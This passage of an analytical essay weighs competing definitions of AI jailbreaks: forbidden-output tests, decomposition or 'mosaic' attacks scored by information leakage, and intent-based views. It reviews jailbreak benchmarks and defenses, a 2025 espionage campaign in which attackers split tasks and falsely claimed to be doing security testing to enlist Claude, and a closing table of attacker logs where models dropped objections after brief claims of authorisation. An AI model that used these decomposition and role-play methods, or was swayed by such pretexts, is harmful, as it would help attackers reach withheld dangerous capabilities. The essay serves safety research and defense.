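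Requiring a forbidden output is practical because a judge can decide from the reply alone, without guessing the user's motives or finding out what happened afterwards, and different judges mostly reach the same verdict. For a test of jailbreaks described in *AI Security Leaderboard* by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), staff at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, labeled 600 replies. A second person labeled a fifth of them again. Their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

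The test is also easy to repeat. MLCommons sent 264 harmful requests to eight models, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The requests and the judging standard stayed the same, so the comparison measures the effect of the rewriting fairly directly. However, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack, possibly because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, so the measure is imperfect.

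A forbidden reply also gives the developer something specific to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. It is harder to see what the town would fix. It could forbid the question about odd numbers, but the user could ask another question that separates bidder 5 from bidder 6. To stop the attack, the town would have to change the policy itself, either by no longer answering yes-or-no questions about the winner or by limiting how many each person may ask.

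The argument I find hardest to answer is about blame.

A town clerk who gave the same three answers would have followed the rules exactly, and whoever wrote the rules would be at fault for letting the secret out. Counting those answers as failures of the model would give developers a reason to train it to refuse questions it is supposed to answer. This is a strong argument about the model, but it doesn't show that the secret was safe. Someone who calls the attack a jailbreak can agree that every answer was correct and still hold that the safeguards as a whole failed.

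### A bad rule or a badly enforced one

In the clerk's case, the rule was bad but the clerk enforced it well. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan argue in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) that every defense has these two parts, a definition of unsafe outputs and a way of enforcing it, and that researchers should test them separately. To study enforcement alone, they chose an unambiguous definition, under which an output is unsafe if it contains the word "purple".

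The researchers trained three small open models to avoid the word. With the better of two training methods, the models avoided it every time in reply to ordinary questions that invited it. The researchers then used an automated search to find strings of text that made the models say the word when added to a question. With these strings added, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Training the models against such strings protected them completely from new ones of the same kind. But when the researchers ran the search again on the retrained models, the models avoided the word less than 9% of the time. Three defenses that screened or altered the prompt also failed on most questions once the researchers adapted the attack to them.

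A filter that blocks every reply containing "purple" enforces this rule. Kim and colleagues applied the same approach to a real benchmark for toxic language. When they blocked every reply that the benchmark's own scoring tool rated as toxic, the measured toxicity of all five models fell to zero, with no loss on a test of reading comprehension. They took this as a warning about benchmarks, because a perfect score means only that a defense enforces the benchmark's definition, which may be poor. The classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench, rejected 64.3% of one model's answers to harmless reading questions.

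The town could install a filter that always blocks replies naming the winner, and the user would still learn that bidder 6 had won. This partly supports the output view, because enforcement did not fail. But a better list of forbidden replies would not help either. Kim and colleagues distinguish the outputs that are unsafe from those that a developer's definition covers, and point out that attackers can exploit the difference between the two. "No" is not an unsafe output that the definition missed, because it is not unsafe by itself. To cover the attack, the town would need a definition that applies to sets of replies. Kim and colleagues deliberately kept to a simpler case, strings that are harmful whatever the user asked.

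### Forbidden replies that are no use

The output test can also count too many replies as jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues define a violation as content that breaks the policy, but in their experiments they measured success by searching replies for stock refusals, such as "Sorry, I cannot". They counted any reply without one as a successful attack, even gibberish. Anthropic made a similar point about overcounting when it told Pliny that his screenshots contained only general information.

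MLCommons tries to deal with this by giving each reply two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures how far the reply treats the harmful behavior as acceptable, and "enablement" measures how far it helps someone carry it out. Background facts anyone could find get 1 for enablement, and specific information that materially increases the user's ability gets 2. The two scores are independent because a reply can condemn an act and still explain how to do it. Separate rules for each type of harm turn the scores into a verdict. This is a clear improvement on checking whether the reply contains an apology, although Maple and colleagues found that their AI judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe.

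Even a detailed reply may be wrong, and few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and checked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the attack destroys:

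jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the jailbreak got the model to answer. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved about 94% of the grade-school mathematics problems it was given. One attack had a tax of 91%, so only about 8% of the answers it obtained were right. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and an attack's success rate did not predict its tax. Accuracy also fell when attacks bypassed a model's own safeguards. The researchers reworded mathematics problems to sound criminal so that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused them. Some attacks then got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

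Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama and found that the larger models did not lose less performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a different pattern in newer models. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance. Claude Opus 4.6, given the most time to reason, lost 7.7%, and the strongest known attack on Anthropic's classifiers reduced its performance by only 2%. If the Llama pattern had held in newer models, the output test would still greatly exaggerate what some jailbreaks give an attacker.

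The method probably explains some of the difference from the earlier study. Most of the 28 jailbreaks came from experienced testers attacking real safeguards, and Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result. The method cannot explain why Opus lost so much less than Haiku, since both faced the same jailbreaks. The results are limited because they come from one company's models and from harmless multiple-choice questions, and because most of the jailbreaks do not get past current classifiers. Losses were larger on tasks that needed more reasoning, and averaged 40% in a preliminary test with an agent.

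At least for question answering, a forbidden reply from a strong model is now much more likely to be useful than it was in 2025. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. But the tax only compares a jailbroken model with the same model working normally. It does not measure uplift, so an accurate answer could still be available from a weaker model or a textbook. The finding also does not carry over directly to decomposition attacks, which use no disguise that could confuse the model. Any loss in those attacks comes from dividing the task and putting the answers back together.

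### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI applied an output test on a large scale in July 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), defines a jailbreak broadly, as any technique that gets past a model's safeguards. But the leaderboard measures only whether a technique reliably produces forbidden replies about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive or cyber threats.

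The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. Three AI graders scored each reply from 0 to 1. A reply counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 for compliance with the request, 0.75 for relevance, and 0.5 for the share of harmful details it contained from a prepared checklist. A reply that didn't apologize would still fail if it missed any of these thresholds.

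FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of the five areas. To save money, FAR.AI tried every attack on a few requests first and ran only the promising ones on the full set. In Anthropic's contest for its prototype classifiers, a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten questions, so an attack that FAR.AI would call universal might not have qualified.

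| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real attack would cost. The ranking is still useful and shows the output view at its best, because outsiders tested competing models in nearly the same way, found large differences, and could give the developers examples to work on. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness found belongs to a known class of attack for which defenses already exist.

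Compared with the human labels, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If they missed successes at that rate for every technique, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal. The numbers in the table are therefore probably too low. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted, but they found no sign that the errors changed the comparison between models.

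They also chose requests that suit an output test. For half of the requests, the harm had to lie in the information itself, so they avoided any that were harmful only because of a stated purpose or that simple rewording could make harmless. The other half stated a harmful aim more openly. Graders therefore don't have to guess what a user intends, but this selection also leaves out many of the dual-use requests that lead people to disagree about jailbreaks. Even so, the experts who reviewed the first half agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same information often has legitimate uses.

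The leaderboard does not check whether the replies are accurate or provide uplift. Timm and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues as a reason not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable. They left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies and did not combine answers from separate conversations. Each test was one message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up. They advise developers to have filters consider the conversation history, because a user may spread a harmful aim over several turns. But the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are not evidence about decomposition attacks, and a model with the same score could still answer all three questions about the bids.

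## The view that splitting a task is a different kind of attack

Glukhov and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, accept the output test, so they don't count the three questions about the bids as a jailbreak. But they conclude that this kind of attack needs its own name and defenses, because the user still learns who won.

### Mosaic prompts

The argument started with filters. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, asked what a filter on a language model could ever guarantee. They describe a filter as a function f that checks a text x against a set P of permitted texts:

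f(x) = x if x is in P; otherwise f(x) = x′, where x′ is some permitted text, such as a refusal

This covers filters on requests and on replies, good ones and bad ones. Even a perfect one checks a single text at a time.

Even a single text can be hard to judge. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, implies that no general procedure can tell from a program's code whether it will behave in a forbidden way. And if a user has given the model a secret code to write in, the filter can't distinguish a forbidden reply in that code from a harmless string. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealized computers with unlimited memory, and that the point about secret codes assumes a model that can carry out whatever encoding the user describes. Neither result has much to do with the answers about the bids, which are short, plain and true.

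Mosaic prompts, the researchers' name for decomposition attacks in which the pieces come from separate conversations, are closer to that case. In symbols, w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where w is the forbidden text, each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure that joins them. The filter confirms that each e is in P, but it has no access to S or the other pieces, so it can't determine what they will form. For the bids, the pieces are "No", "Yes" and "No", and S is the list of questions with the rule for combining the answers. Glukhov and colleagues credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea. The laws of his fictional robots forbid them to harm people, but he described several robots poisoning a person together, each by doing something apparently innocent.

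They also described an extreme version of the idea. If a filter allows as few as two different replies, a user could in principle have a capable model spell out a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. The answers to the three questions about the bids happen to form such a code. Reading "No" as 1 and "Yes" as 0 gives 101, which is binary for 5, and bidder 6 is number 5 when counting from 0. But in the extreme version the user has to explain the encoding to the model, and a strict filter on requests could block that explanation.

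A year later, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) strengthened the claim in *Position*. An attacker can spread the pieces over different accounts and different companies' models, which they argued makes it impossible to track the whole task. They also conceded that developers may not be looking for absolute guarantees, and may settle for tests showing that a model is safe enough.

This is correct as a claim about filters that read one text at a time, but the same reasoning would blame a model for supplying the alphabet, since every forbidden text consists of letters. Glukhov and colleagues raise this problem themselves and note that a user who knows how to arrange the letters must already know the text. So besides whether the pieces could be combined into something harmful, one has to know how much the user learned from them and how much the user already knew, and the formula for mosaic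 prompts measures neither amount.

### An attacker who wants to know something

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, which Glukhov and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, supplies a measure. It starts from two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" wants the model to produce one of a set of forbidden replies, and scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Jailbreaks belong here, including payload splitting and escalation. An "inferential adversary" wants to learn something and doesn't care how innocent the replies look. What counts is how far the replies move this attacker's beliefs toward the forbidden answer:

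leakage = p(after) × log [p(after) ÷ p(before)]

Here p(before) is the probability the attacker gave to the correct answer at the start, and p(after) is the probability after reading the replies. This quantity's full name is impermissible information leakage. The logarithm alone would measure only the proportional rise in confidence, so going from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as going from 10% to 90%, even though an attacker at 0.9% still has almost no idea of the answer. Multiplying by p(after) makes the second rise count 100 times as much as the first.

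The table applies the formula to the bids, with logarithms to base 2 so that the result is in bits.

| Truthful answers read so far | Belief that bidder 6 won | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 0 |
| One | 1/4 | ¼ × log₂ 2 = 0.25 |
| Two | 1/2 | ½ × log₂ 4 = 1 |
| Three | 1 | 1 × log₂ 8 = 3 |

Each of the three answers leaks 0.25 bits when read alone, but together they leak 3 bits, twelve times as much. This illustrates why people worry about decomposition attacks, and a test that scores each reply separately would miss the combined leak. The alphabet leaks nothing by this measure because it doesn't change what anyone believes about the winner.

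### A limit on what the answers reveal together

A safeguard against this attacker has to limit what a whole set of replies reveals. A safeguard meets Glukhov and colleagues' condition, which they call "information censorship", if expected leakage is at most a limit ε for any k questions, even for the worst attacker the developer has decided to plan for.

Checking every possible set of questions would be hopeless, and when an attacker uses separate conversations the safeguard can't tell which questions belong together. The researchers therefore prove a shortcut. If no single answer has an expected leakage above ε, then k answers together leak at most

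kε + a term for how far the answers depend on one another

The extra term is zero if the answers all follow from one true fact, as they do with the bids. To keep the total below E, a developer can then let each answer leak at most E ÷ k, so doubling k, the number of questions, halves what the model may reveal each time. The guarantee also requires the developer to know k, which isn't possible if attackers can keep opening new accounts.

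The proof is about the expected score, averaged over everything the attacker thinks could be true, which for the bids means all eight possible winners. The table covers only the case in which bidder 6 won, where the three scores of 0.25 add up to 0.75, well short of the total of 3. A developer who checked that each reply in an actual attack scored low would therefore not have limited the total.

### Eight bids and a model that sometimes lies

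Suppose the town treats the winner's identity as forbidden knowledge, whichever bidder wins. Expected leakage, averaged over the eight possible winners, then equals the standard measure of information. Identifying one of eight equally likely winners takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Each truthful answer halves the number of possible winners, which reveals 1 bit, so three answers identify the winner.

Now suppose the model gives a false answer a quarter of the time, at random and without saying so. The most that one answer can reveal is

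1 − H(¼) ≈ 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

where H(¼) = −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing whether the model lied. Three answers reveal at most three times as much, or about 0.57 bits. Even if all three happen to be true, the attacker's belief in bidder 6 rises only to 42%, which scores 0.74 on the scale of the earlier table instead of 3.

The defense that Glukhov and colleagues propose withholds some answers instead of giving false ones. They adapted it from a method for protecting privacy in surveys. The model replies normally with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. To meet the limit, the developer sets t to ε divided by the most a normal answer could leak. For the bids, that is 0.19 ÷ 1, so the model would answer normally 19% of the time.

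| | Always truthful | False a quarter of the time | Silent 81% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that one answer reveals | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Most that three answers reveal | 3 bits | 0.57 bits | 0.57 bits |
| Chance that the attacker then names the winner | 100% | 42% | 21% |
| What an honest user gets | A true answer | A false answer a quarter of the time | Usually no answer |

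Without any answers, the attacker would guess right 12.5% of the time. The two defenses leak the same amount of information, but the attacker is twice as likely to name the winner under one as under the other. A limit in bits is therefore only a rough guide to risk, and a developer who cared about correct guesses would have to calculate their probability separately.

Neither defense works if the user can keep asking questions. If each answer reveals at most 0.19 bits, the limit on the total passes 3 bits at the sixteenth answer. If the model chooses independently each time whether to lie, a user can also repeat a question and accept the more common answer.

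### What honest users lose

Suppose bidders 1 to 4 are the local firms. A reporter who asks whether a local firm won is asking the attack's first question, with only the bidders described differently. If the model gives a false answer a quarter of the time, it misleads a quarter of such reporters.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that this is not a fault of one clumsy defense. Under any safeguard that limits a single answer's leakage to ε, the information that an honest user gains from a reply is at most the sum of three things:

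- ε itself
- whatever would still be uncertain about the user's question if the forbidden answer were known
- whatever the reply tells an attacker about conclusions that are not forbidden

The bound uses whichever forbidden question and attacker give the lowest sum. For the reporter, the second item is zero, because anyone who knows the winner knows whether it is a local firm. The third is also zero if the town treats every bidder's name as forbidden. So the reporter can learn at most 0.19 bits of the 1 bit they asked for, however well the town designs its safeguard. Someone who asks when building will start loses nothing under the bound, provided the date doesn't depend on who won. The bound limits what people can learn when their legitimate questions are close to the forbidden ones, as questions in dual-use work are.

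The researchers compare their approach to the history of data privacy. Companies and agencies once thought that removing names from records would protect people, until others identified individuals by combining the remaining details. In response, computer scientists developed differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of noise to a database's answers. The comparison is a good reason to measure leakage over several answers, but noise is less suitable for a language model. Someone who studies thousands of medical records usually wants an average, in which random errors mostly cancel out, while the secret concerns a single patient. The reporter and the attacker both want to know about the same winner, so noise that hides the winner from the attacker also hides it from the reporter.

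A better option for the town is a fixed list of approved requests and replies, similar to one that Glukhov and colleagues described in 2023. The list could allow only the first two questions from the original attack. Anyone who asked both would still have two bidders left, and the reporter would get a true answer. The town can check this by hand. For a general-purpose model, a developer would have to check every combination of permitted exchanges, which the researchers acknowledge could require unreasonable resources.

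### The experiments

To test whether real models leak in this way, Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They kept only questions that safety filters flagged, so the attacker could not ask them directly. A small model acted as the attacker. It estimated how likely each option was to be correct, asked a larger model behind the filters up to six simpler questions, and then estimated the likelihoods again. If a filter flagged a question or its reply, the attacker received nothing.

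For comparison, the researchers also used leakage to score PAIR, a well-known jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another answers it. An earlier version of the paper (2024) gives the results for one target, Llama 3.1 70B, on 35 biology questions and 64 chemistry questions.

| Attacker's model and subject | Leakage, decomposition | Leakage, PAIR | Flags per attack, decomposition | Flags per attack, PAIR |
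|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Going from a blind guess among four options to certainty would score 2 with base-2 logarithms and about 1.4 with natural ones. Decomposition leaked more than the jailbreak in all four comparisons. Three of the differences are statistically significant, but the one for Mistral in chemistry could easily be chance (p = 0.32). Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR does worse because getting past the filter conflicts with its other goal, getting a clear answer to a question the filter is meant to block. Decomposition can gain a little information from every reply.

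The version presented at ICLR is much larger, with 126 questions in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in computer security, four target models and three attackers. Decomposition again leaked more on average, set off the filters less often and took less time. It also worked against a copy of Llama that the researchers had retrained to forget dangerous material. The retraining cut the model's own score on WMDP from 66% to 37.5% (guessing would get about 25%) and its score on a general knowledge test from 82.4% to 76%. But the researchers lacked the resources to try different settings for the retraining, so this was not a strong test of forgetting as a defense.

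When the attack failed, it was often because the attacker's model wrote questions that left out something the target needed to know, particularly in computer security, where many of the original questions depend on a specific piece of code. Other original questions asked for a single fact and could not be split, so the attacker's model ended up asking them again. Decomposition works when the forbidden answer can be inferred from permitted facts, as the name of the winning bidder can.

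These experiments show that replies which pass the filters can help a small model toward answers it could not request directly. They are much weaker evidence of harm. WMDP's experts did not consider its questions explicitly dangerous, the attacker was given the right answer among the options, and a small model from 2024 had so little knowledge that a textbook might have helped it as much. The filters also flagged some of the split questions, so not every step the attacker tried looked harmless.

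### What the developer would have to know

To apply the theory, a developer needs a list of forbidden questions and the answers to each that count as forbidden knowledge. This list is easy to write for the bids. For a request for malicious code, Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the forbidden answers could be all texts that contain such code. But the 2023 paper used Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can reliably recognize those texts. If so, a developer can write the condition down but can't check whether a model meets it.

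The developer also has to estimate what attackers already know. Suppose someone has heard from a friend at the town hall that the winner is bidder 5 or bidder 6. This person learns nothing new from the first two questions but can identify the winner from the third. A stranger who asked only the third question would still have four bidders to choose from. Since the condition has to hold for the worst attacker in the range, everyone gets the restrictions meant for the person with the inside information. If the developer leaves that person out of the range, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

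An attacker may also have studied the model. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a game similar to the bids example, in which an attacker tries to infer a yes-or-no secret from a model's harmless replies. The attacker first practices on a public version of the same model to learn how its replies change with the secret. The attacker could then infer the secret from replies on a subject that no one thought to restrict, so the developer would have to estimate what attackers know about the model as well as about the bids.

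The two attackers overlap, since PAIR is a jailbreak but leaked information in every comparison. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) analyze jailbreaks themselves as inference, in which the attacker tries to discover a hidden property of the model, such as what triggers a harmful reply instead of a refusal. In their experiments on seven models, attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries, and those who also saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. So one can measure leakage for almost any attack. A decomposition attack still differs from a jailbreak because the attacker can succeed completely without a forbidden reply.

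Other researchers call splitting a task a jailbreak. *JailMeter* (2026) lists splitting a malicious goal into subtasks as a jailbreak strategy. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its own splitting attack with jailbreaks but calls a similar attack a "task-level jailbreak".

### What a separate name changes

The name influences which tests people build. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues attack models with rewritten harmful requests. "Does the winner have an odd number?" is not a rewritten version of "Which bidder won?", so this procedure would never produce it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a separate benchmark for decomposition attacks on agents, with 253 tasks, each split into three to nine subtasks. Three filter models that had not helped write the subtasks judged each one without seeing the rest of the task, to confirm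 that it looked harmless. People also judged 150 of the subtasks, for comparison with the filters' verdicts. Someone building a jailbreak benchmark would discard these subtasks, because a model ought to carry them out.

It also affects which defenses look promising. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes "reconstruction attacks", in which an attacker hides a forbidden request in fragments scattered through one long prompt. Anthropic treats these as jailbreaks, and better classifiers are a sensible response because a classifier can read all the fragments. If the user combines the answers outside the model, each request may be an ordinary question, and a classifier trained to block it would also block a reporter who asks it. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, adopt the same distinction as Glukhov and colleagues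 and assume the developer cannot link the attacker's accounts. They prove that if the attacker gets only one attempt, the trade-off between security and usefulness depends on how legitimate users request the same pieces. If those users keep returning through accounts the developer recognizes, it can block the attack with little effect on them. If they also arrive through new accounts, stronger protection means blocking more of them. Once the attacker can retry and learn which requests get through, the developer can no longer block the attack with so little effect on legitimate users, even if they keep the same accounts.

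Glukhov and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers treat misuse as a computer security problem and use access controls and user monitoring, instead of hoping for a filter that recognizes everything harmful. A developer could do this and still call decomposition a jailbreak. But a team assigned to stop jailbreaks has little reason to adopt these measures if it counts only forbidden replies in its success rate.

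If these attacks have a separate name, a developer could truthfully say that nobody had jailbroken its model while users were still using its answers to work out information it was meant to withhold. Glukhov and colleagues warn that robustness against jailbreaks "provides a false sense of safety". They think developers should publish a figure for leakage alongside the one for jailbreaks, and state what they assumed attackers already knew.

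## The view that the user's intent decides

Asking the town's model "Which bidder won?" makes the user's goal obvious, but asking whether the winner has an odd number hides it, because there are many innocent reasons to ask that. On the intent view, hiding the goal in this way is what makes an exchange a jailbreak. It doesn't matter that each question was harmless, because the user gets help that the model would have refused if the user had stated the goal.

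*Decomposition as a Long-Term LLM Safety Flaw*, an unfinished, undated Palisade Research draft by Reworr, explains how splitting a task hides the user's goal. A direct request leaves little doubt about what the user wants. Each smaller request is compatible with more goals, most of them harmless, so the model can infer less from it. Reworr calls this an increase in information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows more than the other. But Reworr doesn't hold the intent view, and writes that decomposition is not a jailbreak in itself because it only replaces one question with several others.

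This suggests checking an exchange by asking whether the model would still have answered if the user had given the real reason. If someone added that they were trying to work out who won, the town's model would presumably refuse. The intent view can also account for the clerk who follows the rules exactly and still lets the secret out. The clerk did nothing wrong, and "jailbreak" describes what the person at the counter did. But that person said nothing false and only left out their reason for asking, which people don't normally have to give at a public office.

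### What the user has to intend

"Intent" can mean that the user is trying to get what the safeguards withhold, or that the user plans to do harm with it. People with different motives could ask the same three questions about the bids.

| Who asks | Trying to find out who won? | Plans to do harm? | Has the town's permission to try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A losing bidder who wants to put pressure on the winner before the announcement | Yes | Yes | No |
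| A curious resident | Yes | No | No |
| A tester whom the town hired to look for leaks | Yes | No | Yes |
| A reporter with three unrelated questions for an article | No | No | Not needed |

If a jailbreak requires a harmful purpose, only the losing bidder has jailbroken the model. People don't use the word that way. By that definition, almost nothing submitted to Anthropic's program for reporting jailbreaks would count as one, because the people who submit reports mostly mean well. Amazon's researchers had no harmful aim either, and both Anthropic and the government treated the researchers' findings as a jailbreak of some kind.

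The more defensible version requires only that the user try to get what the safeguards withhold. It counts the losing bidder, the resident and the tester as jailbreakers, but not the reporter. NIST's glossary comes close, since its definition requires an intention to circumvent restrictions and does not mention harm. Because the user must be seeking something withheld, this version also excludes the fraudster who asks for a courteous letter, although he too hides his purpose and the model would refuse if he revealed it. Without that requirement, nearly all dishonest use of a model would count as jailbreaking.

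After asking three innocent questions, the reporter has the same answers as the losing bidder and may notice that only bidder 6 fits them. The secret has leaked just as completely, although on this view nobody has jailbroken the model. A town that counted only deliberate attempts would undercount its leaks.

### Usage policies and the constitution

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes close to the version that does not require harm. Under the policy, users may not "intentionally bypass or interfere with" restrictions or guardrails without the company's prior authorization. The user only has to intend the bypass, so a curious user can break the rule without planning harm. Testers whom Anthropic has authorized do not break it, even when they bypass a guardrail.

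The same rule mentions jailbreaking as an example of "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", which is closer to the output test. Someone who asks three permitted questions has given no such instruction. A decomposition attack therefore fits the rule's general wording better than it fits the policy's example of a jailbreak. No clause mentions splitting tasks. The nearest one forbids coordinating malicious activity across several accounts, or creating several accounts, to avoid detection or get around guardrails. It would cover a losing bidder who used three accounts, but not one who asked all three questions from the same account.

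The policy applies an intent test more directly to personal information. It prohibits compiling information on people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". Each fact may be public and harmless, but the collector's purpose makes the collection forbidden. A similar rule about dangerous tasks would explicitly cover decomposition attacks.

Anthropic did not add one when it revised the policy in the autumn of 2026. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes, which took effect on November 12, clarify existing rules, and new examples show how the rules apply to Claude's longer and more independent work. The omission matters more for the definition of jailbreaking than for enforcement. The policy already forbids using Claude to create malware or weapons, so a user who assembles either from innocent-looking pieces has broken it even if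 no one calls the method a jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, also addresses purpose. It says Claude should not do harmful things or "facilitate humans seeking to do these things", and "seeking" refers to what the person wants. But it also says that causing harm directly is generally worse than enabling someone else who chooses to cause it. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, and considers the first more culpable. A model that answers split questions is in the teacher's position but has less evidence of what the person wants, because the teacher at least sees the same student throughout the course.

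One reason the constitution gives for Claude to follow Anthropic's more specific guidelines is that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal. These guidelines may cover ambiguous cybersecurity requests and known jailbreak patterns. In a decomposition attack, most of the evidence about the user's intent is therefore available to Anthropic but not to the model that has to answer.

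### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic has described splitting up tasks as part of a jailbreak in at least one real case. In mid-September 2025, it detected a spying operation that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

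Claude had been trained not to take part in such attacks. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic wrote that the attackers got Claude to take part "by jailbreaking it". The company said they split the operation into small, innocent-seeming tasks without telling Claude their real purpose. They also falsely told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing.

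The full report, which Anthropic published under the same title, never uses the word "jailbreak". It calls the deception "role-play" and "social engineering", and identifies role-play as the key to getting Claude to cooperate. It describes the splitting separately, as part of how the attackers built their system, and notes that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". It also describes the lie slightly differently, saying that the human operators claimed to work for security firms themselves.

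So the summary does call splitting tasks jailbreaking, but only in combination with a lie, and Anthropic never claimed that splitting alone would have been enough. It probably would not have been, because some of the tasks involved breaking into computer systems and taking data. Unlike the three questions about the bids, which need no cover story, those tasks look legitimate only to someone who believes the owner has agreed.

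It is also unclear how much of the operation was hidden from Claude. According to the full report, the attackers' system used Claude to divide the attacks into tasks for other copies of Claude. If so, at least one copy may have handled nearly the whole plan and accepted it as authorized testing. But the report also describes separate software that tracked each attack and combined results across sessions, so perhaps no copy saw the whole plan. The campaign is strong evidence that lying about a purpose can defeat a model's training, but weaker evidence about how much splitting an attack into steps adds to the lie.

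Anthropic's spokesperson gave SecurityWeek a stricter test seven months later. The campaign clearly meets one of its requirements, meaningful help with something dangerous, even though Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret. Whether the attackers also got past the company's core safeguards depends on which safeguards count as "core". Anthropic dismissed Pliny's results partly because he had only persuaded the model not to refuse, and its account of the 2025 campaign also mostly describes persuasion. After the campaign, Anthropic improved its cybersecurity classifiers but did not disclose whether the attackers had got past one meant to block them.

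On a strict reading of Anthropic's later test, a campaign in which Claude helped a foreign state break into several organizations might not count as a jailbreak. A more charitable explanation is that refusal training was still a core safeguard for the model used in 2025. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic described jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". That description also fits the campaign poorly, because the attackers presented their tasks as routine technical requests. Anthropic has called deception about purpose jailbreaking, but has never defined jailbreaking as such deception.

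### What attackers' prompt logs contain

The best evidence on how criminals deal with safeguards comes from Cisco's security research group, Talos, which studied files that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had left on attackers' machines. The attackers had exposed the files by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published on August 4, 2026, describes the collection as significant and gives counts for some cases, but not the total number of logs or attackers.

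| Case | Material described | How the user presented the work | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass e-mail to a database of old addresses | 5 sessions | As messages to former users of the sender's own site | Called the plan "phishing-adjacent", then dropped its objection |
| Tests of Brazilian shops, health care sites and other services | 64 sessions with more than 500 commands | As professional security testing | Refused some steps and carried out others after brief claims of ownership |
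| Access to video from live camera services without an account | 2 sessions with more than 4,200 tool actions | As a hacking competition | Did most of the technical work |
| Hephaestus, an automated hacking toolkit | More than a dozen specialized agents and 15 sets of instructions | As narrow tasks in neutral language | Showed little or no sign of refusing |

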